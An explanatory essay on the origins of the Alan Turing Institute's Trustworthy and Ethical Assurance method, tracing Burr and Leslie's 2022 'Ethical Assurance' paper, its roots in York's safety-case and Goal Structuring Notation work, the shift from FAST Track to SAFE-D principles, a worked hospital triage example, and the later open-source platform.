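# The origins of the Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance methodology in the work of Christopher Burr and David Leslie

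## Where did the idea of an ethical assurance case come from?

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a method for arguing that an AI system or other data-driven technology has some ethical property, such as fairness or explainability. A project team states an ethical goal, sets out the claims that must be true for the goal to be met, and attaches evidence to those claims so that an outsider can inspect each step. The finished argument is called an assurance case. The TEA Platform is open-source software for building and sharing these cases. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, designed the platform with colleagues at the University of York, according to the Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*.

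Christopher Burr and David Leslie, both of the Turing Institute, proposed the method under its earlier name, ethical assurance. They released their paper, *Ethical Assurance*, as a preprint in October 2021, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version in June 2022.

In 2022 Burr belonged to the institute's Public Policy Programme, which began work in May 2018 on research and tools for governments. Burr also held the main grant behind the paper, from the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub. *More than a checklist exercise*, a later blog post from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), gives Burr's title as Senior Researcher in Trustworthy Systems. Leslie had written guidance on AI ethics for the UK government in the same programme. *The Future of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the software company Kainos, lists Leslie as the institute's Director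 of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research. BMJ Research Forum's biographical note, *David Leslie*, lists Leslie as a founding editor of *AI and Ethics*.

These are posts in ethics and policy. Much of the safety engineering in the paper came from York. In both versions, Burr and Leslie thank Ibrahim Habli, a York specialist in safety cases, for comments on drafts.

### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

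Burr and Leslie, following an engineering standard, define an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a particular use in a particular setting. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Other assurance cases cover security, availability or maintenance.

Aviation and nuclear power rely on assurance cases because manufacturers there have to convince regulators that their designs meet strict standards. An assurance case explains how the test reports show this, so the regulator doesn't have to work it out. In the preprint, Burr and Leslie add that writing the case also helps the company itself. Engineers have to compare their design with specific properties, such as which software hazards they have found, and specific criteria, such as whether they have brought each risk below its threshold. This can reveal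 a problem before it does harm. They think this matters most where regulation is stringent.

A case for a real system contains many linked claims, and the links are hard to follow in prose. Researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to show these links in diagrams, originally for safety-critical industries such as traffic management and nuclear power. A GSN diagram has six main kinds of element. Goals are the claims, and solutions are the items of evidence at the bottom of the diagram. Strategies describe how a group of lower goals together support a higher one. Contexts, assumptions and justifications record the conditions under which the reasoning holds.

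The 2022 paper reprints a small example of a safety case, for a control system. The case's top goal, G1, is that the control system is "acceptably safe to operate". A context attached to G1, called C1, specifies the system's operating role. For example, the system might be a component in an aircraft that will fly only in well-defined environments. G1 means little without C1, because a component that is safe enough in one role can be dangerous in another.

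An engineer can get from G1 to evidence by following six steps that Burr and Leslie take from Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis at York and later work. The engineer identifies the goal, defines its basis, chooses a strategy to support it, defines the basis of that strategy, elaborates the strategy into lower goals, and identifies the evidence. For the control system, an obvious strategy is to argue hazard by hazard. The engineer would then have to explain why the list of hazards is complete, write a lower goal for each hazard, and attach the test or analysis that supports each goal.

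Kelly also wanted the case to develop with the system. It starts as an outline of objectives and expected evidence, gains detail as engineers learn more about the design, and finally includes evidence from testing and implementation.

The logic of an ethical assurance case draws heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* dealt with how people actually support claims. Burr and Leslie illustrate it with the example of a knock at the door. You hear knocking (the evidence) and conclude that it is very likely your friend (the claim, with "very likely" as its qualifier). The conclusion is reasonable only because your friend is due at about this time. Toulmin called that connecting assumption the warrant, and writing warrants down later became a step in building an ethical assurance case. Such an argument can fail without a logical error, for instance if a neighbour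 was also due. Assurance cases share this weakness, since their evidence makes a conclusion probable and new evidence can overturn it. Burr and Leslie say that Toulmin heavily influenced argument-based assurance, the general practice of giving another party grounds to accept a claim about a system, but they do not trace the influence through particular engineers.

In the preprint, they write that the structure of their cases is "closely modelled" on tools such as GSN. Although GSN's influence is clear in both versions, the matching passage in the published one omits the phrase and keeps only the point that ethical assurance has fewer kinds of element than GSN, so that people without engineering training can take part.

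### What York had already done for machine learning

Researchers had applied assurance cases to machine learning before Burr and Leslie wrote. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson surveyed how developers can produce evidence about a machine-learning system. They divided the work into four stages (data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment) and listed desirable properties for each. A trained model, for example, should perform well and be robust, reusable and interpretable. They also identified methods that can supply evidence for each property. Details of regularisation, a family of techniques that keep a model from fitting the quirks of its training data, can support a claim that the model is robust. Several of the same researchers tied this work more closely to assurance cases in guidance that York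 published in 2021.

In 2020, Francis Rhys Ward and Habli wrote an argument pattern for one of these properties, interpretability. An argument pattern is a reusable template for the claims and evidence that a given kind of goal requires. The top claim in theirs has three slots: "The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}." A hospital team would fill them in with its own model, the kind of interpretability its clinicians need, and the setting in which they will use the model.

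Burr and Leslie admired this research but thought its scope was too narrow. Some frameworks described as end-to-end began at data collection, too late to catch historical discrimination that shapes a project before that stage. Others treated social problems as technical ones. As an example, Burr and Leslie cite the failure of many contact-tracing systems during the Covid-19 pandemic, which they attribute to a lack of public acceptance. Their most important criticism was that the literature covered only a few goals, mainly safety and security.

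They had good evidence for this last point. Under the 2021 York guidance, interpretability can count as a safety requirement only where the developer can clearly link it to a safety outcome. Ward and Habli likewise wanted an interpretable model because it helps show that the system is safe to operate. A patient may want an explanation for another reason, such as to give informed consent, and an assurance case whose top-level goal is safety has no natural place for that. Burr and Leslie also borrow the example of a power station that runs safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings.

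Burr and Leslie weaken their own complaint in two places. In a footnote, they concede that "safety" could be stretched to include pollution, and say their real target is the habit of setting priorities by technical and legal standards. They also note that Ward and Habli begin by asking why a project needs interpretability at all, so the pattern might serve other goals as it stands. The York template could therefore already carry an ethical claim, but it lacked an account of which ethical goals to put at the top and how a team should arrive at them. The Turing Institute had been writing about both questions for government.

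### The institute's guidance for government

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), Leslie's guide for civil servants, is the starting point. Leslie argues that when people do work that requires intelligence, others hold them answerable for its accuracy and fairness. A machine that takes over the work cannot answer for anything, so the people who build and use it need principles that define what they must answer for. The guide provides these principles at three levels, from the most general to the most concrete.

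At the top are the SUM values, so called because they "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible work. Leslie draws them from bioethics and human rights, and a team uses them to decide whether a project is ethically permissible in the first place. There are four:

- Respect: protect people's ability to make free and informed decisions about their own lives, and their right to be heard.
- Connect: safeguard human contact and social cohesion, and bring a diverse range of people into the design and use of the system.
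- Care: look after the wellbeing of everyone the system affects, and minimise the risk of misuse.
- Protect: treat people equally, and consider effects on the public interest, on future generations and on the biosphere.

Leslie expects the values to conflict in particular cases and asks teams to discuss the trade-offs.

The FAST Track principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) apply to the work of building a system. Fairness has a minimum threshold, which Leslie calls discriminatory non-harm. To meet it, the team must use representative, relevant and accurate data, keep unjustifiable variables out of the model, avoid discriminatory effects on people's lives, and train users to apply the system without bias. Leslie also tells the team to choose a more transparent system if theirs processes social or demographic data and is too complex for anyone to confirm that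 its inferences do not discriminate. Accountability means that people answer for their part in the work from start to finish and that others can trace what they did. Sustainability requires the team to make the system safe and ethical in its wider effects, partly by assessing its impact on stakeholders. Transparency means that the team must be able to justify its process and that the people affected must be able to understand the outcome.

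Of Leslie's four principles, accountability and transparency govern how a team works, while fairness and sustainability are the qualities the team has to answer for.

The most concrete level is the process-based governance framework. It is meant to carry the values and principles through every stage of a project, so that the team can justify both the finished system and how it was made. For example, the team starts a Dataset Factsheet early in the project and keeps it up to date with where its data came from, how it processed them and why it judged them representative. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) describes the framework more fully, in a version for the Department for Business and Trade. In that version, a team considers possible harms before it starts, logs its governance actions, consults the people affected and writes a summary report. In his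 guide, Leslie calls for effort in proportion to the stakes, so a spam filter needs less of this than a system that looks for cancer in blood samples.

In 2020 the institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published a second piece of guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, with Leslie as a principal co-author. Burr and Leslie cite it in their paper when they contrast explainability, as the more inclusive goal, with the interpretability that Ward and Habli had built into a safety case. In the preprint they also cite it for the idea of presenting information in layers, with a plain-language version for non-specialists.

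According to the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), the government's 2021 National AI Strategy then recommended turning the official guidance on AI ethics and safety into workbooks, which led to a series of eight built around process-based governance. The 2022 paper cites two workbooks, *AI Sustainability in Practice* parts I and II, which list both Burr and Leslie among their authors.

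### How much of the guidance went into the paper

The preprint's abstract describes ethical assurance as "built upon a process-based form of project governance". It does not name Leslie's 2019 framework, but it is safe to infer that the phrase refers to it, because Leslie co-wrote the paper and had named the framework "process-based governance" two years earlier.

In both versions, Burr and Leslie cite the 2019 guide as a reference for impact assessments when they discuss evidence. They observe that documents a team produces anyway, such as impact assessments and datasheets, can support the claims in an assurance case. The two traditions fit together best here, because process-based governance produces records that an assurance case can use as evidence. Reusing these records also fits Burr and Leslie's criticism of the many auditing and documentation tools then available, which they say arrive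 "a moment too late", after the decisions that matter have been made.

Burr and Leslie describe the building of a case as a cycle of "reflect, act, and justify", the paper's best-known formula. They say that Kelly's growing safety argument influenced it, and that they joined the two ends of Kelly's sequence to make a circle. But the words also appear in Leslie's 2019 guide, where he tells teams to "continuously reflect, act, and justify" as they put the values and principles into practice. The formula seems to combine Leslie's wording with Kelly's idea of phases, although the paper introduces it without citing the guide and only Kelly's influence is documented.

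### From FAST Track to SAFE-D

TEA's ethical goals usually start from a different list, the SAFE-D principles: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data. Burr and Powell's *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (November 2022), a report on mental health technologies, includes these principles in its framework. The table below takes its definitions from the Alan Turing Institute's 2023 guide and matches each principle with the closest FAST Track principle. The matches in the last column are inferences from the definitions.

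| SAFE-D principle | What a project team has to do | Nearest FAST Track principle |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Keep considering the risk of harm to people after the project has ended | Sustainability |
| Accountability | Make the process and its decisions understandable to others, and assign clear roles and duties | Accountability, with transparency of process |
| Fairness | Identify whose rights and interests the system may affect, and prevent impermissible discrimination and wider injustice | Fairness |
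| Explainability | Help people to explain how the system behaves, which depends on its users and setting as well as its algorithm | Transparency of outcomes |
| Data | Check the quality of the data, and keep attributable records from the start of the project | None; Leslie dealt with data mainly under fairness |

Three of the five names are the same in both lists. The match for transparency is the least certain, but the 2023 guide offers some help. In it, the institute maps "transparency" in the government's Data Ethics Framework onto its own principles of accountability and explainability together. That framework is a different list from Leslie's, but his transparency had the same two halves, one for the process and one for the outcome, so it would divide in the same way.

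The paper seems to date from midway through the change from FAST Track to SAFE-D. The abstracts of both versions list "sustainability, accountability, transparency, fairness, and explainability", which are all the FAST Track principles plus explainability, the E of SAFE-D. The preprint uses neither acronym. The dates also fit, with FAST Track in 2019, the mixed list in 2021 and SAFE-D by name in 2022. It is therefore a well-supported inference, though not an established fact, that SAFE-D grew out of FAST Track.

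The list has varied slightly since then. The 2023 guide lists safety as a separate principle and spells the acronym SSAFE-D. According to the Open Source Initiative's webinar summary, *Operationalising the SAFE-D principles for Open Source AI*, Leslie presented the S as safety. Booklets that the Alan Turing Institute prepared with the Ministry of Justice, including *SAFE-D Principles* and *Design Phase Activity Booklet* (2025), return to sustainability and call the D "data responsibility". They present the principles as goals for discussion rather than rules.

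The D may come partly from engineering. According to Burr and Leslie, Ashmore and colleagues wanted training data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The 2023 guide's definition of data quality uses all four words. It also includes "representative" and "up-to-date", which match two of the checks Leslie listed under data fairness in 2019.

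## How does the 2022 paper say an ethical assurance case is built?

Burr and Leslie start from a gap in the tools for AI ethics. By 2021 researchers had proposed several standard documents for AI projects, including datasheets, which describe how a dataset was created and what it is for, and model cards, which report how well a model performs. Others had proposed ways for auditors to trace and review a team's decisions. Burr and Leslie accept that these tools help, but object that they come late and are separate from the work being assessed, so a team could complete every form without changing how it designs or builds anything. In a footnote to the preprint, they mention test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the software, as one practice meant to avoid this problem. Habli had pointed it out to them.

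Burr and Leslie also find the tools disorganised. In 2020 Miles Brundage and colleagues sorted many of them into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, to help developers make claims that others can verify. Burr and Leslie argue that these mechanisms are not sufficient for that purpose, but acknowledge in a footnote that Brundage's team knew this and had suggested argument-based assurance in an appendix.

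Ethical assurance is meant to supply the missing argument. Burr and Leslie define it as a process of using structured argument to provide "reviewable assurance" that a set of normative claims about a system's ethical properties "are warranted given the available evidence". This definition closely follows their definition of argument-based assurance, except that the claims now concern ethical properties and the assurance must be reviewable, meaning that other people can inspect and contest it.

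The method also responds to three complaints Burr and Leslie make about existing work on machine learning, which they say started too late in a project, treated social problems as technical ones and covered too few goals. They offer a model of the project that begins before data collection, deliberation that includes the people affected, and a form of argument that can be used for any ethical goal. They think the narrow range of goals does commercial harm too. If companies do only what regulation requires, the market can become a "race to the bottom". Burr and Leslie give the privacy scandals in digital advertising as an example.

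### Principles as starting points

An ethical principle such as fairness gives a team a reason to act, which a stronger reason can outweigh (philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason). The team also has to work out what the principle requires in its own project. Burr and Leslie therefore answer the common objection that principles are too vague to guide an engineer by saying that principles were never supposed to settle a decision alone.

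Burr and Leslie compare two chatbots, one that supports children's education and one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders. Both should respect individual autonomy, but what that means depends on the setting. In mental healthcare, a professional may need to restrict a severely ill patient's freedom, and can do so while still respecting the patient's autonomy during treatment. Burr and Leslie do not work out what autonomy requires for the schoolchildren, or show how a team would decide what it means in a particular setting.

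This view of principles comes mainly from principlism, an approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed in the 1970s. It has four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, these principles are binding but not absolute, and none automatically ranks above another. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), Beauchamp explains that people get from such general principles to decisions by specifying them, which means adding detail until the principle fits the case.

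Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also does research and so owes care to current patients and knowledge to future ones. One specification of these duties forbids doctors from using their own patients in their research. Another allows it if they tell the patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. Burr and Leslie quote a sentence about this process of fitting principles to tasks. They credit it to Beauchamp and Childress, but their reference list points to a 2004 chapter by Beauchamp and David DeGrazia.

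Burr and Leslie take the method of reflective equilibrium from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise both until they fit together. The result is justified but remains open to revision. Burr and Leslie add conditions on the discussion, such as equal participation and correcting power imbalances. Without these conditions, a team could reach a coherent view by leaving out everyone who disagrees.

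A technology's harms may also be impossible to foresee before its release, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. Burr and Leslie agree that some harms will escape notice, especially those that build up slowly. They claim only that early reflection will catch the easily identifiable ones. They also reject "unforeseeable risk" as an excuse for careless teams.

### The project lifecycle

Burr and Leslie divide a project into design, development and deployment, each with four activities, so that a team reflects early and keeps doing so. The table lists the activities in order, and the questions in the last column condense Burr and Leslie's examples.

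| Stage | Activity | A question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Project planning | Does this problem need AI at all, and whom could the project harm? |
| Design | Problem formulation | Is entry into care within six months of an official visit a reasonable measure of a child's being "at risk"? |
| Design | Data extraction or procurement | Are we collecting more than we need, and did people consent? |
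| Design | Data analysis | Are we seeing only the patterns we expected? |
| Development | Preprocessing and feature engineering | How should we group people by gender or ethnicity, and can we justify leaving out measures of deprivation? |
| Development | Model selection and training | Does the setting call for a model that is easier to interpret, such as a decision tree? |
| Development | Model testing and validation | How accurate is the model for each subgroup? |
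| Development | Model documentation | What will later users need to know about the model's intended use? |
| Deployment | System implementation | Could the system worsen existing inequalities? |
| Deployment | User training | Will people rely on the system too much or too little? |
| Deployment | System use and monitoring | Have conditions changed since we collected the training data? |
| Deployment | Model updating or deprovisioning | Can we adjust the model, or should we withdraw it and plan again? |

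The boundaries between stages are loose, and a team may have to return to an earlier one. If testing shows that the data are unbalanced, for example, the team goes back to data collection. The model is circular because withdrawing an old system often means planning a new one.

At each point in the lifecycle, the team follows a cycle of "reflect, act, and justify". It reflects by setting its ethical goals and working out which properties the project and system must have to meet them. It then acts to establish those properties, and justifies the result by compiling evidence of what it did.

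Burr and Leslie illustrate the cycle with the goal of sustainability. At the planning stage, a team assesses the project's possible effects on people and communities, and the assessment becomes evidence that the team has met this goal in the design phase. The assessment can show that the team looked for harms in time to avoid them, but evidence of the system's actual effects must come from later in the cycle.

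### The five elements

The finished case has five kinds of element. Burr and Leslie say their account of these is an overview of the method, not a user guide.

- The **top-level normative goal** states the ethical quality that the team wants to establish.
- **Property claims** are statements about the project or the system that help to establish the goal. A project claim concerns how the team worked, such as whom it consulted. A system claim concerns the product, such as its user interface.
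- The **warrant** is Toulmin's connecting assumption, which here links the evidence to a property claim.
- An **evidential claim** describes what a piece of evidence shows.
- The **evidence** is the document itself, such as a test report.

The evidence supports the goal, but a team usually starts with the goal and collects evidence as the project goes on.

### A fair triage tool

Burr and Leslie work through the example of an imaginary hospital tool. A machine-learning model uses an incoming patient's symptoms and physiological measurements to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate, and offers guidance to the healthcare professional. The team worries that the tool could distribute health outcomes unfairly, both by how it classifies patients and by how it influences the professional's diagnosis and choice of treatment.

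During planning, the team talks to patients and other stakeholders about what health equity means to them. The team learns that fairness also depends on explainability, because patients need to understand a recommendation to consent to it. The team could treat either goal as part of the other, give them equal rank with shared claims beneath them, or build a separate case for each. Burr and Leslie make explainability a sub-goal of fairness, for simplicity.

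The goal then needs precise wording. "This decision support tool is fair" is too vague to use because it doesn't specify which notion of fairness the team means. A better first attempt is that using the tool "helps advance health equity". The improved version is that the use of the tool by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity. This wording has slots for the system, the context and the goal, much like Ward and Habli's template for interpretability. Notes attached to the goal describe the algorithm and define health equity.

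This is clearer about who uses the tool and where, but it is slightly weaker because "helps" has become "can help", and almost any tool can help under some conditions. A reviewer would want the definition of health equity to include how much improvement counts, and for which patients.

Next, the team goes through the lifecycle looking for properties that the goal requires. If many local patients have poor working conditions, the team should ask whether the model includes variables that capture the resulting health risks. If it doesn't, the team can still change its plans for data collection. If the team finds that the likely harms outweigh the benefits, the right decision may be to stop the project.

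One risk the team finds is diagnostic access bias. People differ in their access to healthcare, so some groups are missing from medical data or have had less accurate tests. The data then misstate how common a disease is in those groups. The team asks clinical experts and social care workers who know the source of the data to look for this and other biases. It can then make the property claim that it consulted a panel of experts to independently assess the dataset and ensure that "the effect of bias has been minimised" before model development.

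That sentence contains two claims. Minutes of the meetings would show that the consultation took place, but only the panel's findings and the team's response to them could show that the team had minimised the bias. Burr and Leslie say that the claim is insufficient for "at least two reasons", but the published article gives only one, that the goal needs other claims as well. The preprint gives the other reason, that the claim needs evidence.

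How much evidence a claim needs depends partly on the reader. An internal reviewer who trusts the team may accept a plain statement where an external auditor would ask for supporting documents. One document can also support several claims in different parts of the case, as an equality impact assessment from the start of the project might. Burr and Leslie suggest that regulators could require such documents.

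### What goes wrong without a warrant

Suppose the team now claims that the model's outputs are fair because it trained the model with a particular fairness constraint, a mathematical condition on the model's predictions. The team presents the results of that process as evidence. Even if the results are accurate, a reader has no reason to accept the claim without knowing that this constraint is a suitable measure of fairness for triage.

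The argument can fail even when its evidence is accurate. Burr and Leslie mention adjusting the classifier so that its outputs are uncorrelated with a protected attribute, such as ethnicity. Suppose 20 in every 100 patients from one ethnic group will deteriorate, and 10 in every 100 from another. If the tool has to flag both groups at the same rate, say 15 in 100, it will miss at least five deteriorating patients in every 100 from the first group, however good its predictions are. The team's evidence would show equal rates even though the tool was failing the patients at greater risk.

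In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) describe a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was discriminatory because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. ProPublica's critics replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The two sides were using different measures of fairness. A warrant would record why a developer chose to satisfy some measures and not others, but the company that developed COMPAS has not made its reasons public.

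For the triage tool, Burr and Leslie suggest a warrant that the constraint is legitimate because a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it, after deliberation, as the best way to put the project's notion of fairness into practice. This only partly answers their earlier question of whether the fairness process was "reliable or appropriate". A fair discussion can make the choice appropriate, but the case would also need technical evidence that the technique is reliable.

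Burr and Leslie call the warrant one of the hardest parts of a case because the team has to state assumptions it may not have noticed. The team often writes it last, once the claims and evidence are in place. Burr and Leslie admit that this can lead to after-the-fact rationalisation, but point out that writing the warrant can also expose a faulty assumption while there is still time to do more work.

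### Judging the evidence

Burr and Leslie look to the law for standards of evidence, where three principles guide fact-finding. Evidence is relevant if it bears on whether a claim is true. It is material if it bears on something the court has to decide, so evidence of a breach of contract that both parties accept is relevant but no longer material. It is admissible if no further rule, such as the rule against hearsay, excludes it. An assurance case needs similar limits because people accept some evidence in conversation, such as anecdotes, that a court would not.

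A reviewer has to apply these standards at more than one level. A test report may be good evidence for a claim without being enough to establish it, and well-supported claims may together fall short of the goal. Burr and Leslie also count something as evidence only if the recipient judges that it supports a reasonable inference. For this reason, they want the top-level goal to rest on a value that both sides already share, such as human dignity.

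The comparison with a court is imperfect because an ethical assurance case does not, by default, have a judge to rule on admissibility or an opponent with a motive to attack the evidence. Burr and Leslie say there is no general answer to how a reviewer should evaluate particular evidence.

### Active enquiry and the growth of a case

In place of an opponent, Burr and Leslie offer "active enquiry", an idea they develop from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill argued that a society can sustain trust only if people have ways to "actively check one another's claims". Publishing information does not guarantee this. A company in a legal case can be fully transparent and still make its claims hard to check, by giving the other side a huge number of documents at the last minute.

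Burr and Leslie therefore want a team to treat its case as part of a conversation. Stakeholders may challenge the evidence, the goal itself, or the weight the team gives that goal. O'Neill warned that checking is hard for most people, and Burr and Leslie name some of the obstacles, including intellectual property rights and limited technical knowledge. They also worry about automated documentation, citing Google's tools for producing model cards. If software writes the records, developers may stop reflecting on their work, and everyone else may have more documentation to read.

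A case that is open to challenge has to change over time, so Burr and Leslie adopted Kelly's idea of building it in phases. For the triage tool, the first version might state the goal and list the evidence the team expects to collect. The team would add the expert panel's findings and the test results during development, and monitoring data after the hospital starts using the tool. Burr and Leslie have a moral reason for continuing to update the case after that. Social norms change, so people may no longer be satisfied with a case they accepted when the system was new.

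### Argument patterns and the simpler notation

Safety engineers save time by reusing argument patterns instead of building every case from scratch. For ethical assurance, Burr and Leslie prefer patterns that emerge from practice. If several cases about protecting human dignity in criminal justice ended up with the same structure, later teams would have grounds to start from it. Alternatively, stakeholders could develop patterns together through deliberative dialogue, in which participants consider an issue from several points of view and try to build a consensus.

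The first route needs a stock of finished cases, but Burr and Leslie described their proposals as still "in their nascency". Agreement between cases is also imperfect evidence of quality, because teams with similar backgrounds could overlook the same problems. In the preprint, Burr and Leslie warn that patterns often suit only the setting they came from. They say a pattern for software security in finance would differ drastically from one for the safety of people who use medical devices.

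Burr and Leslie also accept that the simpler notation they chose for non-specialists can express less than GSN. None of its five elements is equivalent to a GSN strategy, which seems an important loss. The warrant connects evidence to a property claim, so a team can justify each claim in its triage case without explaining why those claims together are enough for health equity.

### From preprint to article

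The preprint is dated 12 October 2021, and the journal received the manuscript on 20 October. The journal accepted a revised version on 21 May 2022 and published it online on 22 June. The article appeared in the first issue of the 2023 volume, so some citations date it to 2023.

For the article, Burr and Leslie heavily cut their introduction to argument-based assurance, removing most of the material on its benefits, Kelly's six steps and the use of patterns in safety engineering. They also dropped an argument about the history of AI ethics. In 2020 Carly Kind had described a "third wave" of AI ethics, which focused on practical ways to achieve justice after earlier waves had focused on principles and technical fixes. In the preprint, Burr and Leslie object that this history may reflect "Twitter trends and conference culture". They trace AI ethics back to human rights and bioethics, which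 grew out of resistance to atrocities such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and argue that demands for justice depend on principles philosophers had worked out. In the article, they mention the third wave without disputing the history, and write more about the limits of documentation.

Other parts are longer in the article than in the preprint. The preprint's "Foundational Values" heading has nothing under it, while the article has a fuller account of how values and principles guide a project. Burr and Leslie also moved the lifecycle ahead of the method and redrew it as a circle instead of a spiral.

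The triage example fits the method better in the article than in the preprint. In the preprint, the imaginary team considers a range of ethical values and realises by itself that fairness depends on explainability. In the article, the team learns this from talking to patients and other stakeholders.

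## How did the method become a software platform?

Burr and Leslie end their paper by proposing an online platform where a team could build its ethical assurance case in stages and open it to different groups of stakeholders. They suggest this because a case can grow large, especially when several goals share claims. Safety engineers already had tools of this kind, some of which track the reports and logs a project produces and notify developers of relevant changes.

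Burr and Leslie also wanted to connect the software to a store of argument patterns. Someone starting a case about fairness would answer questions about which concept of fairness they meant and get guidance on fitting the principle to their project.

Burr and Leslie's most technical suggestion was a metamodel, a formal description of the elements a case can contain and how they can connect. The Object Management Group, a consortium that sets standards for the computer industry, already publishes one for assurance cases in general. With a metamodel, an auditor could filter a large case to see only the goals that concern them, and a non-specialist could read a simpler version of a technical claim. Burr and Leslie did not decide whether ethical assurance should follow that standard or use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), but they acknowledged that someone would have to decide.

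### A proposal to the Council of Europe

Burr and Leslie were also working on a much larger framework, which the institute submitted to the Council of Europe in September 2021, a month before the preprint. The council's committee on AI was drafting elements of a legal framework based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The institute released its framework publicly in February 2022.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which a team first answers questions about its system and the setting in which people will use it. Simple conditional rules turn the answers into a report that gives a provisional risk level and lists the goals the team should concentrate on. The team then plans how to involve stakeholders and assesses with them how the system could affect people's rights. Finally, the team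 builds an assurance case to show that it has met its goals.

In this assurance case, as in the paper's, the team reflects, acts and justifies, collects evidence throughout the project, and keeps the case open to challenge. The case can start from the SAFE-D goals, although here the S stands for safety, and sustainability is one of the properties a safe system needs. Leslie and colleagues also give more practical help than the paper does. For each goal, they list properties to establish, such as bias mitigation and non-discrimination for fairness, and supply sample claims.

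The case has only three components: goals, property claims and evidence. It has no separate warrant to explain why a piece of evidence supports a claim. Instead, the team asks at the end whether its evidence is sufficient and whether the property claims are "jointly sufficient" for the goal. The second question covers the step from property claims to the goal, which the paper's five elements leave unexplained, but the case has no element for recording the answer.

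Leslie and colleagues show why such questions matter. A team might cite a report on stakeholder engagement as evidence that stakeholders approved a design. The report would look like good evidence until a reviewer learned that the team had only sent people the plans, given them a week to object, and counted silence as approval.

While writing the framework, Leslie and colleagues came to believe that a single digital platform would be the best way to deliver it. They designed the opening questionnaire as an interactive form. For the other parts, they wrote templates that a programmer could turn into forms.

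The name SAFE-D may also predate the October 2021 preprint, which does not use it, if the proposal submitted in September already contained the name. The public version of the proposal is not enough to confirm this, because its summary mentions an event in December 2021, so someone revised at least that part after the submission.

### The first code and a new name

Work on the software seems to have begun around the time of the preprint. In March 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *assuranceplatform*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, listed the code repository as over four years old, so the institute must have created it by early 2022. Several packages in the server's requirements list have version numbers dated October 2021, which suggests that work started in late 2021. The programmers named their folders "eap", for Ethical Assurance Platform.

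Burr contributed code, but colleagues wrote most of it. By about early 2024, Aoife Hughes, Nick Barlow and Markus Hauru had made about 580 of the repository's 827 recorded changes, and Burr 56. The repository's citation file lists seven authors, all at the institute, including Burr but not Leslie.

The institute announced the prototype with the November 2022 report on digital mental healthcare. In that report, Burr and Powell call the method "trustworthy assurance". They say the name allows for a wide variety of goals, including safety and clinical efficacy, although their own interest is in ethical ones. They define the assurance as "reviewable (and contestable)", whereas Burr and Leslie had written only "reviewable" in their paper. The addition changed the wording more than the method, since Burr and Leslie had already argued that stakeholders should be able to challenge a case.

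The report's table of elements leaves out the warrant, and one of the report's examples shows why this matters. The developers of a therapy chatbot for returning service members claim that it is an accessible alternative for people who do not want to talk to a human therapist. Their evidence is a study in which service members rated one avatar, "Lisa", as the most "friendly and realistic". Burr and Powell point out that a reviewer could reject this evidence, because a friendly avatar does not make therapy accessible. If the developers had been required to write a warrant, they would have had to explain how the avatar's ratings support the claim of accessibility, and might have noticed the problem before a reviewer did.

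Burr and Powell use the example to make the case for argument patterns. They developed two with the help of stakeholders, one for fairness and one for explainability. Working with stakeholders was one of the two ways to develop patterns that the paper had recommended.

They deliberately left out much of GSN because they expected its formal rules to put off the stakeholders in their workshops. In the report's online conclusion, the Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Creating a Culture of Trust*, they accept that this left their proposals with no direct connection to the more formal work in safety assurance. They thought developers and engineers would be more likely to adopt the method if it were closer to GSN.

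### The partnership with York

York was the obvious place to look for help with GSN, and Ibrahim Habli at York had already commented on drafts of both the paper and the mental-healthcare report. In April 2023 the Turing Institute and York began a joint project funded by the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation.

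The University of York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describes the researchers' plan to study whether three pieces of York's work could give the method "a more robust foundation": GSN, the 2021 guidance on assuring machine learning, and a new argument pattern for ethics. They would test the method in digital healthcare and mobile robotics and then extend it to other areas.

Zoe Porter, Habli, John McDermid and colleagues published the ethics pattern in *AI and Ethics* in 2023, as *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. York's researchers were therefore writing templates for ethical goals three years after Ward and Habli's template for interpretability. Burr and Leslie did not favour patterns that experts write in advance. Burr and Powell are more accepting of such patterns, and call Ward and Habli's legitimate because its authors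 were experts and the work had passed peer review. The developers recommend Porter's paper as further reading in the TEA repository, but this does not show that they built the software around it.

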